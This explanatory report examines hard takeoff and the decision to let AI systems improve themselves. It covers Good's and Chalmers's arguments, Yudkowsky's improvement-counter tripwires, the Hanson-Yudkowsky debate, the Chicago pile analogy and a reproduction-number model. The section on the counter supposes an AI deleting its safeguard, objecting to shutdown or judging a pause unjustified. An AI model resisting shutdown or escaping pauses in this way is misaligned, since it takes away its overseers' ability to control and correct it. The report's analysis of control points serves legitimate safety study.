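# Hard takeoff and the decision to let an AI begin improving itself

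## What is being decided, and by whom

A hard takeoff is a rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months. That would be too fast for governments, courts and company boards to respond step by step. The most commonly proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each improved AI system is better than the last at producing the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s and for decades interested mainly a few philosophers and technologists, but AI companies now factor it into their plans.

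In December 2025 Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, told the Guardian that people would have to decide by 2030, and perhaps as soon as 2027, whether to let AI systems train themselves. He called this an "extremely high-stakes decision" (Landymore, *Anthropic’s Chief Scientist Says We’re Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom*). He worried that people might lose control of a process with no person in it, or might not even know what the AIs were doing.

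Landymore was skeptical, writing that talk of doom also advertises the product and that many researchers, including Yann LeCun, doubt language models can become so powerful. Kaplan also acknowledged that progress might stall. Since then, money and people have moved towards self-improving AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and that a start-up named Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, predicts that by the end of 2028, more likely than not, someone will be able to tell an AI to make a better version of itself and it will do so without further help.

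The executives and staff of a few companies are in a position to make the choice Kaplan described as humanity's, because humanity has no way to make it collectively. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to hand as much of their research as they can to their own models within about two years, with people eventually only reading the results. Some staff want others to have a say. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by the count of the US think tank IFP, asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

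In this report, the switch moment is when a team could let an AI begin improving itself and must decide whether to do so.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Writers disagree about how fast a "hard" takeoff is. The *AI takeoff* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months and a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days and moderate if it takes months or years. A six-month takeoff would therefore be hard on the first scale but only moderate on the second. For the decision, the useful distinction is whether people have time to correct mistakes. Over ten years, a legislature can watch the first effects, pass a law and fix its flaws, but over ten weeks the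 rules in place at the start would probably apply throughout.

Forecasters also disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to require a plan.

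### Good's argument

The case for expecting a loop at all goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
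4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations omit this condition, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

The first three steps are hard to fault, since the third follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from them. A machine might design a slightly better one, which designs another slightly better than itself, and the improvements might then peter out. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled this gap with two assumptions. The first is that the first machine to surpass its makers does so by some definite margin. The second is that any machine which surpasses its maker by that margin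 can build another that surpasses it by the same margin. If both hold, the series never stops, and enough steps lead to superintelligence, meaning an AI about as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The second assumption is the crucial one, and Chalmers named it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

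How far self-improvement can go depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and no generation is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than those people. An observer who saw only the first generation could not tell which case it belonged to, because the first gain is 10% in both.

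Thorstad thinks diminishing returns are normal in research. He compares the search for ideas to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold over the same period, and the industry made up the difference with enormous increases in labour and capital. This is a good reason not to assume the proportionality thesis, but it does not refute the thesis for AI, because automated researchers would themselves be an enormous increase in labour. Chalmers also needs the thesis to hold only for enough generations to get far past human level.

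Good's argument contains no timetable, which an argument for a hard takeoff needs. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a simple one, which Chalmers quotes. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which point speed would have passed every finite limit. Physical limits rule out that result, as Chalmers says, and Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. But the example shows why believers in a hard takeoff insist that doubling times must shrink. By Thorstad's reckoning, intelligence that doubled every two years would still need twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

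Chalmers showed that the argument does not need general intelligence. It works for any ability if having more of it makes a system better at building systems that have it, and he suggested programming as a candidate. In principle, the loop does not have to begin at human level either. A team that waits for an AI to match people in every ability could therefore be watching for the wrong thing. Chalmers also qualified each step with the phrase "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its ability to create others. His examples include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A laboratory's refusal to start the loop is a defeater in this sense, and Chalmers was inclined to think obstacles of this kind are the most serious ones an intelligence explosion faces.

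### Three meanings of self-modification

When people say that an AI modifies itself, they may mean that a program edits its own code, a model changes its own weights, or a model does the research used to build its successor.

The oldest picture of self-improvement is a program that edits its own code. Scientific American presents Good's idea this way, with a system clever enough to rewrite itself producing a smarter version, which rewrites itself in turn. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" of 2003 are a theoretical design of this type, and nobody had implemented one when Chalmers wrote. Today's language models fit the picture badly because their abilities lie mostly in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the program that runs those numbers is comparatively short. A model can do better work by improving the software around it, such as its tools and standing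 instructions, but this doesn't change its weights.

Changing the weights would be more like a person learning a job. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, explains that AI systems do not ordinarily do this while they work. A system can draw on its training data and on whatever someone supplies with the task, but it cannot accumulate skills over time.

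Laboratories are now pursuing the research route. A model suggests ideas, writes code and runs experiments, and the results go into a different, successor model. The model that did the work may itself be unchanged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement in these terms, as an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company has not reached that point. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Toner and colleagues note. In September 2026, Claude was already leading 26% of Anthropic's model research under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

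Companies disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Fortune found that some use the term whenever an AI helps make the next model, while others reserve it for full autonomy. Full autonomy has not yet arrived, but under the looser definition AI began improving itself long ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

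The difference between the three activities matters for control. A program that edited its own code might run through a thousand versions overnight on a single machine, with nobody watching. A laboratory that wants a successor model has to find many chips, run them for a long time and get various people to agree.

### Where a person can say no

Those people come in at different stages. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, starts as a set of ideas about data, algorithms or training methods. Research leads decide which ideas get computing time and can turn any of them down. Researchers then run experiments on smaller models, and someone can stop a test or decline to scale up its result. Engineers and a growing number of AI agents write the code, and a reviewer can reject a change before it is merged. Someone must then commit chips to the long training run, and someone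 can halt it partway through. Testers measure what the finished model can do and how it behaves, and can advise against using it. If they are satisfied, managers may give it to the company's own staff or withhold it. Finally, executives decide whether to release it to customers.

Outsiders see only the release of a model, but withholding release doesn't stop the loop, because a company can already be using an unreleased model to develop its successor. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in their own research before the public gets them. They warn that AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. To break the loop, someone would have to refuse earlier, either by keeping the new model out of research or by declining to start the next training run.

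Earlier still, people can refuse single experiments and single pieces of code. These decisions are small and numerous, and people are already giving some of them up. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in. The company also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, since Claude writes code faster than people can check it. An engineer with four hundred changes to approve in a week can still reject any of them, but won't have read most of them. People have kept more control over choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust, where Anthropic still saw Claude well behind skilled staff in mid-2026.

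Whichever of these points a team means to use to slow or stop the work, it has to settle in advance what signal marks the switch moment, and who decides what happens then and by what rule. Anthropic similarly says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A company could easily track its models' research skills every week without ever agreeing who may stop the work, or appoint a board with full power to stop it but no measurement that would cause the board to meet. Since 2001, researchers, companies and legislators have come up with very different combinations of signal and rule.

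### One moment or a gradual handover

There may be no single moment when someone switches self-improvement on, although the discussion so far assumes there is. In Anthropic's account of its own history, the change was gradual. Until 2023 people wrote the code themselves. Then they pasted in snippets from chatbots, then agents edited whole files, and now agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. At each step people adopted a better tool, and no one ever had to decide to let an AI improve itself. Similarly, the founder of a growing firm can hand over the accounts, then the hiring, then the choice of products, and be unable to say afterwards when she stopped running it.

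Measurement may help less than one would hope. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected automation to speed up further automation, while others expected it to stall at tasks that AI cannot do, and both groups could explain the same evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a limit on general intelligence, while enthusiasts saw poor software tools that someone would soon fix. Toner and colleagues concluded that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

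Even if AI begins improving itself gradually, some of the steps have dates. A training run begins on a particular day, and so does the first one that no person has to approve. People can also set a threshold within a gradual process. Children mature gradually, but the law sets an age of adulthood, and this works tolerably well because everyone can count years. It is still an open question whether anything in AI research is as easy to count.

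## The seed AI plan of 2001–2008 and the comparison with a nuclear reactor

In an early safety plan for the switch moment, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) advised programmers to make a self-improving system keep a running total of its improvements and stop when the total grew too large. Yudkowsky wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit he had helped found. Its declared goal was to build an AI that would improve itself past human level and stay benevolent. Nobody had yet designed such a machine, and the Institute had not begun to write the program.

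Yudkowsky called the machine a seed AI, meaning one "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Programmers would write only the beginning, and the system would do the rest by rewriting its own code. For safety purposes, Yudkowsky assumed that a program without general intelligence could start this process and that the rise to superintelligence would take weeks or hours. He compared this to planning a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. But he also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

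Yudkowsky's model for a primitive seed AI was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko consisted largely of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which altered other heuristics, including the ones that made the alterations. It designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and became champion without having played a person before. Then it stopped finding improvements. Yudkowsky thought that Lenat had nevertheless taken a tiny but real risk in switching it on, because nobody had run such a program before and the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had at least calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the equivalent question about Eurisko.

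### Counting improvements

A hard takeoff becomes possible when an AI has enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting itself. Neither depends on how well the programmers have taught it to care about people, so an AI could become capable of taking off before they were ready to let it. Yudkowsky's plan therefore called for a "controlled ascent", which he paraphrased as "Slow down and ask for directions". This was a temporary delay to let the programmers catch up.

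He imagined a system, similar to Eurisko, that makes 1,000 improvements on an average day. A new heuristic counts as one improvement, as does a better parameter setting. In the simplest version, the system pages its programmers, saves its state and shuts down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. It checks the total after every improvement, since a lot can happen between hourly checks.

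Yudkowsky then described a better version, which counts only the improvements that no person has validated. From time to time a programmer presses a button that means, in his words, "We've been watching and you still looked OK as of half an hour ago." Improvements up to that point no longer count towards the limit. The rest trigger a series of responses:

- At 10,000 the system sends the programmers an early alert.
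- At 50,000 it stops pursuing self-improvement but keeps running.
- At 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. The margin allows for learning that carries on automatically.
- At 51,050 a separate piece of code shuts it down anyway. This backup is for a system advanced enough to hold the earlier limits as goals of its own, in case it fails to act on them.

This version measures how much the system has changed since anyone last checked it. A team can allow 10,000 improvements an hour if it watches closely and keeps pressing the button. If the team leaves for two weeks, the system pauses once it has changed too much. Anthropic's engineers now receive more code from Claude than they can read, and have let a similar gap open between what has changed and what they have checked.

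The steps have to be automatic because nobody could reach the office in time to take them. Suppose the imaginary system starts at its normal rate of about 42 improvements an hour and the rate then doubles every hour. It passes 50,000 improvements in the eleventh hour, and the next thousand take less than a minute and a half. The programmers might arrive the next morning, examine the system and decide whether to let it continue.

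Yudkowsky gave the programmers much less guidance on that decision than on the trigger. He expected that almost none of the alarms would be followed by a takeoff. If a takeoff did seem possible, the programmers should let it proceed only once the AI's goals were sound enough for it to keep correcting its own idea of what is good, including mistakes they had made. But he offered no test of this as definite as the number 50,000. He also thought a well-designed AI would eventually conclude that the programmers had lost their nerve, and that no sound set of goals could justify a permanent delay.

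Yudkowsky acknowledged the counter's weaknesses. It measures quantity, so a brilliant discovery adds no more to the total than a trivial adjustment. A primitive AI might mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. A more advanced one would notice an eight-hour shutdown and might object. He therefore wanted such an AI to adopt the pause as its own goal, because too much unsupervised change might damage its values. This seems circular, because the pause is supposed to protect the programmers against an AI whose values are still unreliable. He answered that an AI could understand a request to slow down well before it was fit to handle a takeoff. That may be true, but his answer still relies on the AI having learned at least that much correctly.

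The counter also suits Eurisko better than it suits a modern language model. Eurisko's heuristics were separate items that a program could list. Training a language model repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and nobody could say how many improvements a training run contains.

In this plan the programmers alone decide whether to let the AI begin improving itself. Yudkowsky wrote that a project in the middle of a hard takeoff should call the Institute's adviser on hard takeoff, and that the adviser should tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky, because public panic would add to the danger. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), calling the neglect of politics a "fundamental error" in the Institute's analysis. He was replying to both the book and the guidelines for AI developers that the Institute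 had based on it, and he quoted Yudkowsky's expectation that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

In a mailing-list exchange that Hibbard (2003) answered in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel traced much of the disagreement to a division between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected true AI to arrive gradually. If a takeoff lasts a few hours, an automatic counter is about the only rule quick enough. But this doesn't settle who should choose the limit or who may switch the machine on, and a legislature could decide both questions years in advance.

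### Fizzle or explosion

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden explosive rise. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, posted on 1 December, and in another post the next day, Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving process should either fizzle out or explode, and that steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely.

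Yudkowsky reasoned from what had driven progress before. Natural selection improved brains without the brains improving natural selection in turn. People then improved technology with brains that stayed much the same. In both cases a roughly constant process improved something else, and the results were fairly smooth. An AI that rewrites itself is both the improver and the thing improved. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. Mathematically, progress no longer depends only on elapsed time, because its speed at any moment depends on the level already reached.

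One of Yudkowsky's examples of a fizzle was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it can run on its own code and become 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find further savings. Each gain would be smaller than the last, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, and the total would never exceed 25%. Eurisko had run out of improvements too. An explosion might begin when a slowly improving AI seized a large number of computers on the internet, or when it came to understand the theory of AI as well as human researchers do. Yudkowsky said that any outcome between a fizzle and an explosion would require the law of diminishing returns to be exactly right, a condition he called a narrow "keyhole".

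A commenter replied that someone who could not calculate the trajectory should not rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that even if nobody knows exactly where an asteroid will go, astronomers can estimate the size of the gap it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. That is a good answer if the gap for a six-month takeoff really is small.

A simple growth model gives a way to check. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", which is how strongly the problem resists effort. When an AI supplies the effort, both may rise with its capability, A. Economists often summarize the net effect in one equation:

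rate of improvement = k × Aʳ

Here k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r sets how strongly a system's capability affects its rate of improvement. If r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if r is below 1, it improves less than twice as fast. The table shows how long a system that starts out improving by 10% a year would take to become a hundred times as capable.

| Exponent r | Kind of growth | Years to grow a hundredfold |
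|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 990 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 180 |
| 0.9 | Slightly slower than exponential | 58 |
| 1 | Exponential | 46 |
| 1.1 | Infinite after 100 years | 37 |
| 2 | Infinite after 10 years | 9.9 |

In these figures, a gentle rise doesn't require r to fall within a narrow range. Growth is exactly exponential only when r is 1, but every value between 0 and 1 produces growth that continues indefinitely without exploding. Even at 1.1, where the equation eventually gives an infinite result, the first hundredfold gain takes 37 years, and people living through it would have trouble distinguishing it from exponential growth. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the dispute, records a similar objection, based on a model in which a large range of one parameter gives a continuous takeoff.

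The table also shows that Yudkowsky's argument depended on a fast start. If the system starts out improving by 10% a day, every figure in the last column becomes a number of days, and a hundredfold rise takes between five and nine weeks whether r is 0.9, 1 or 1.1. All three would be hard takeoffs. The initial speed of improvement can therefore matter more than whether returns diminish. Yudkowsky moved towards this position in the comments, where he said his real prediction was that an AI would not happen to progress on a human timescale. This is more plausible, since there is no reason for computers to work at our pace. But another commenter pointed out that people would do most of the work at first and make the hardware for some time afterwards, which would tie the early stages to human speeds.

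The philosopher Toby Ord has since given another reason to doubt that self-improvement must either fizzle or explode. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he observes that each round of self-improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time, because someone or something must design, build and train the next system. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, capability never becomes infinite at a finite date, however much each round adds, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. Ord finds it plausible that growth would start at a human-driven rate, speed up as machines shortened each round, settle at a much faster exponential rate and then level off.

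So the mathematics does not support Yudkowsky's dichotomy, but this is only mildly reassuring. Ord points out that even without an intelligence explosion, AI that made research ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year.

### The pile at Chicago

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* notes that people often compare recursive self-improvement with the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky preferred to compare it with the first nuclear reactor, and *Why AI may not foom* lists this comparison among the models of takeoff in the 2008 debate. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the reactor in November 1942 in a court under the stands of a disused football stadium at the University of Chicago. The reactor, which they called a pile, was a stack of graphite blocks, many of which held lumps of uranium.

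When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three more neutrons fly out. Some escape from the pile, and other materials absorb some. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number that go on to split another nucleus. (This is not the k in the growth equation.) A chain of fissions dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is exactly 1, when the pile is "critical", and grows if k is above 1. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so each new layer of blocks raised k a little.

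Fermi could measure how close the pile was to criticality before it became critical. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and in a pile below criticality each one starts a short chain. These chains multiply the neutron count by 1/(1 − k), which is ten when k is 0.9 and a hundred when k is 0.99. As k approaches 1, the count rises steeply, but its reciprocal falls steadily towards zero. Fermi could plot a quantity of this kind against the number of layers, correcting for the pile's changing shape, and extend the line to find the layer at which it would reach zero. He predicted that the pile would become critical at about the 56th or 57th layer.

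During construction the crew kept strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium in the pile and took them out only to make measurements. On the night of 1 December Herbert Anderson's shift finished the 57th layer, and the count showed that the pile would start if they removed the last strip. Anderson later admitted that he was tempted to do it and become the first person to run a chain reaction. Fermi had foreseen this and made him promise to take the measurement, lock the cadmium in place and go to bed.

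The next day, Fermi directed the approach himself. George Weil drew the last control rod out by hand, a short distance at a time. At each stop Fermi used a slide rule to predict where the neutron count would level off, and the team waited to see whether he was right. Late in the morning a safety rod crashed into the pile because someone had set its automatic trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. That afternoon he told Weil to pull the rod out another foot and announced that this time the count would keep climbing, which it did. Less than half an hour later he ordered a safety rod in, and the reaction stopped. In case the rods failed, one colleague stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding up an emergency rod, and others waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it.

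Fermi gave the order, but Arthur Compton, who headed the project, gave permission to run the experiment in the middle of a city. Compton had planned to use a site in the woods outside Chicago until a labour dispute delayed construction there. He did not ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins. He later explained that Hutchins could not judge the physics and could only have said no, which Compton believed would have been the wrong answer. Anyone who proposes to leave a dangerous decision to experts has to consider that Compton, though right about the reactor, also chose which of his superiors would have a chance to refuse.

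The multiplication factor that afternoon reached about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. In the posts that he and Hanson collected, Yudkowsky stressed that the reaction would have died away if the factor had been only slightly lower, at 0.9994. The pile's behavior with 56 layers was a poor guide to its behavior with 57.

Two minutes is a long time for a nuclear reaction to double, and the pile took that long because some of the neutrons from uranium fission emerge late. At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 generations of neutrons. Over 99% of the neutrons are prompt, meaning that they emerge at once, and in a graphite pile they cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all of them were prompt, the doubling time would have been little more than one second. But about 0.65% come from fragments of split nuclei that take several seconds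 or even a minute to decay, which raises the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second. As long as the chain cannot continue without these delayed neutrons, the reaction grows slowly enough for a person to move a control rod. Above a factor of about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain by themselves, and at 1.01 the pile would have doubled about five times a second.

The same distinction may apply to AI. If a laboratory needs months to train each successor model, and every substantial gain depends on a new training run, the training time acts like delayed neutrons and gives people months to react. An AI that could make large gains just by rewriting the software around it would have no such delay. Ord notes that loops of this kind can take seconds, though he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Regulators could learn more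 from a fall in generation time than from another rise in a benchmark score, and Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times.

The Chicago experiment shows that people can calculate where a dangerous threshold lies, approach it in small steps and back away after crossing it. The team also kept the ability to start a reaction separate from the authority to do so, since Anderson could have started one on the night of 1 December but did not have permission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the image of control rods in 2026 when he argued for slowing AI's part in building its successors.

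Fermi, however, had a tested theory that related the clicks of his counter directly to k. Before the Chicago pile, his group had built about thirty smaller ones that could not become critical, and from these they learned how their graphite and uranium behaved. AI research has nothing comparable yet, although recent economic models define a reproduction number that would correspond to k. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the law of growth. A system that improved by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months would look explosive, but a curve that never becomes infinite also fits those figures.

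The pile was also passive, in that its multiplication factor, k, depended on the graphite, the uranium and the position of the rods, all of which the team controlled. In a self-improving AI, each discovery might make the next one easier or harder, so k could cross 1 without anyone adding anything. Self-improvement is also harder to reverse than the pile's reaction, which died away once the cadmium was back in. A laboratory can restore last week's copy of its AI, but it can't make its researchers forget what the newer version discovered, and a rival may have learned it too.

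### One laboratory or the whole economy

Hanson's side of the 2008 debate relied heavily on the idea that rivals learn from one another. He thought history consisted of a few eras of steady growth, each much faster than the one before, and that in the next era the world economy might double in weeks or months. But he doubted that a single machine in a single laboratory would outgrow everybody else. He argued that most innovation comes as many small improvements spread over many firms, each of which relies on tools that others have made. He imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools were so good at making better tools that it expected to overtake the rest of the economy, and he asked whether any sensible investor would believe its business plan.

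Hanson cited the real case of Douglas Engelbart, whose group developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. The group explicitly aimed to make people better at developing further tools, yet Engelbart did not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that a computer might make its user 10% better at such work, but people still had to do nearly all of it, so the loop's multiplication factor stayed below 1. The outcome might have been different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. When Hanson protested that office computers had surely raised productivity by more than 10%, Yudkowsky answered that only the part of the gain that went into making still better tools mattered.

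In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to measure how strongly chip design feeds on itself. Intel's engineers would have to design their next chips on computers from 1998, or would receive sealed computers from 2018, ten years ahead. If chip design already fed strongly on itself, progress should slow down or speed up by a similar proportion. Yudkowsky expected much smaller effects, though he admitted that he could not answer for Intel. The test is a good one because it changes only the tool. A laboratory could run it today by taking its newest model away from some of its researchers.

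Yudkowsky also argued that many minds cannot replace one larger mind. Four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, and a thousand scientists who read one another's papers cannot combine their knowledge as a single brain would. He therefore thought one AI with an enormous amount of hardware might do things that no network of firms could.

Events since 2008 fit Hanson's view better on this point. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, helped by published research and by staff who move between them. But according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, Hanson also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks much less likely. And ideas could spread more slowly if companies leave more of their research to private AIs. If Hanson is right, however, no one team controls whether AI begins improving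 itself, because the other laboratories would carry on if one paused.

Alexander describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the heir to Hanson's side of the argument. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates the economy takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be fast by current standards. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at AI research, someone will build one that is fairly good at it, and many people will already be using it. With so many firms looking for an advantage, a large gain is unlikely to go unused until one of them suddenly finds it.

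Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was human evolution. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in layout, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. Christiano replied that evolution did not select for the ability to produce technology, so an easy gain could go unused for millions of years, whereas AI companies are constantly trying to make their systems useful. This reply seems strong where companies know what they are looking for, but weaker where a useful ability appears only after several other pieces are in place.

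Yudkowsky also answered that AI can pass through the human range very fast. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* quotes the remark that AIs were roughly level with the best human Go players for "a week in late January". He added that the economy may be a poor warning signal, because regulation and habit could keep AI out of housing, medicine and much else until it was already dangerous. In 2021 the two men settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, as something to bet on. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, though neither man had thought a gold medal by 2025 likely.

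Christiano thought the question mattered because a gradual takeoff would make the danger obvious beforehand and leave time to experiment with safety methods and make policy. *Soft-hard takeoff* accepts that there would be warning but doubts that the experiments would help much, since methods that work on narrow systems may fail on a general one. *Why AI may not foom* suggests planning for the gradual case anyway, because the prospects for a safe hard takeoff look grim and the effort may do more good where it has a chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky's bridge rule, to build for the heaviest load, favours preparing for a hard takeoff instead. His improvements counter is useful at any speed and takes very little effort, so it doesn't require choosing between the two. He recommended it for every self-improving system, however primitive, if only so that the programmers would not come in one morning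 to a program they no longer recognised.

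## A reproduction number for AI research

Fermi could tell from his neutron counts how close the pile was to a chain reaction. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a number that AI researchers could use in a similar way, called the recursive reproduction number, R. The name recalls the number epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person goes on to infect. As with the pile's multiplication factor, the boundary between growing and dying out is 1.

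The model describes a whole research operation, including its people, chips and testing procedures as well as its AI. Burtsev measures research ability by how cheaply the operation can complete a fixed set of research tasks, so a 1% improvement means that the tasks cost about 1% less. Four quantities determine what such an improvement leads to:

- The recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which a 1% improvement would raise the productivity of further research if the laboratory could make full use of it.
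- The surviving share, χ (the Greek letter chi), is the fraction of that gain that gets through the development pipeline. Some of it disappears when AI-written work fails its tests, waits for a reviewer or never reaches the next model.
- The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which a 1% improvement lowers the productivity of further research, because the easier ideas have gone.
- The delay, τ (tau), is the time between an improvement and its return as faster research.

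Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The lead slows the laboratory down at once, because the remaining ideas are harder. After a delay of τ it also speeds the laboratory up, because a better AI is helping with the research. If v is the current speed of progress, the two effects combine as follows:

yearly change in the lead = v × (χa × the lead a time τ ago − σ × the lead now)

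A steady lead stays steady if χa equals σ. The ratio of the two is the reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

If R is above 1, an improvement raises productivity more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next one, and the lead grows from cycle to cycle. If R is below 1, the productivity gain is too small to offset the added difficulty, and the lead fades. The laboratory still makes progress, but eventually it is little further along than it would have been without the lucky discovery.

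In one of Burtsev's illustrations, a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. A 1% improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, but only half of that gain is realized, and 1.5% does not make up for the 2% lost to harder ideas. R is therefore 0.75. If the laboratory raised χ to 0.8 just by making better use of the same model's work, the realized gain would be 2.4% and R would be 1.2, above the boundary of 1.

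The switch moment could come from a change in office procedure as well as from a cleverer AI. For example, Anthropic's automated code reviewer shortens the queue for Claude's work, so it probably raises χ. Burtsev points out that χ can be high even with many people involved, provided they assess and adopt the AI's work efficiently. It can also be low in a fully autonomous system, if most of the system's output fails evaluation.

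The speed of progress, v, multiplies both effects and so drops out of R. A laboratory that doubled its budget would make faster progress but be no closer to the boundary, unless the money removed a bottleneck that had been keeping χ low.

### Fast and slow on either side of 1

Close to the boundary, the lead grows each year at a rate λ (lambda) of approximately:

λ ≈ vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

The product vσ is the rate at which research gets harder at the current speed of progress. If R is 1.2, vσ is 0.2 per year and the delay is half a year, then λ is 0.04/1.12, or about 0.036, and the lead takes about 19 years to double. If R stays at 1.2 but research moves ten times as fast, so that vσ is 2, and the delay falls to three months, then λ is 0.4/1.6, or 0.25, and the lead doubles in under three years. These inputs are all illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

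In the slow case, the lead would grow by less than 4% in a year. If R were 0.9 instead, it would shrink by less than 2%. It would be very hard to tell the two cases apart using benchmark scores, even though only the first process amplifies itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the same problem with feedback models in general, which are extremely sensitive near their boundaries, while the available measurements of AI ability are rough. A laboratory could spend years with R above 1 and find out only when something else, such as a new data centre, sped up its research.

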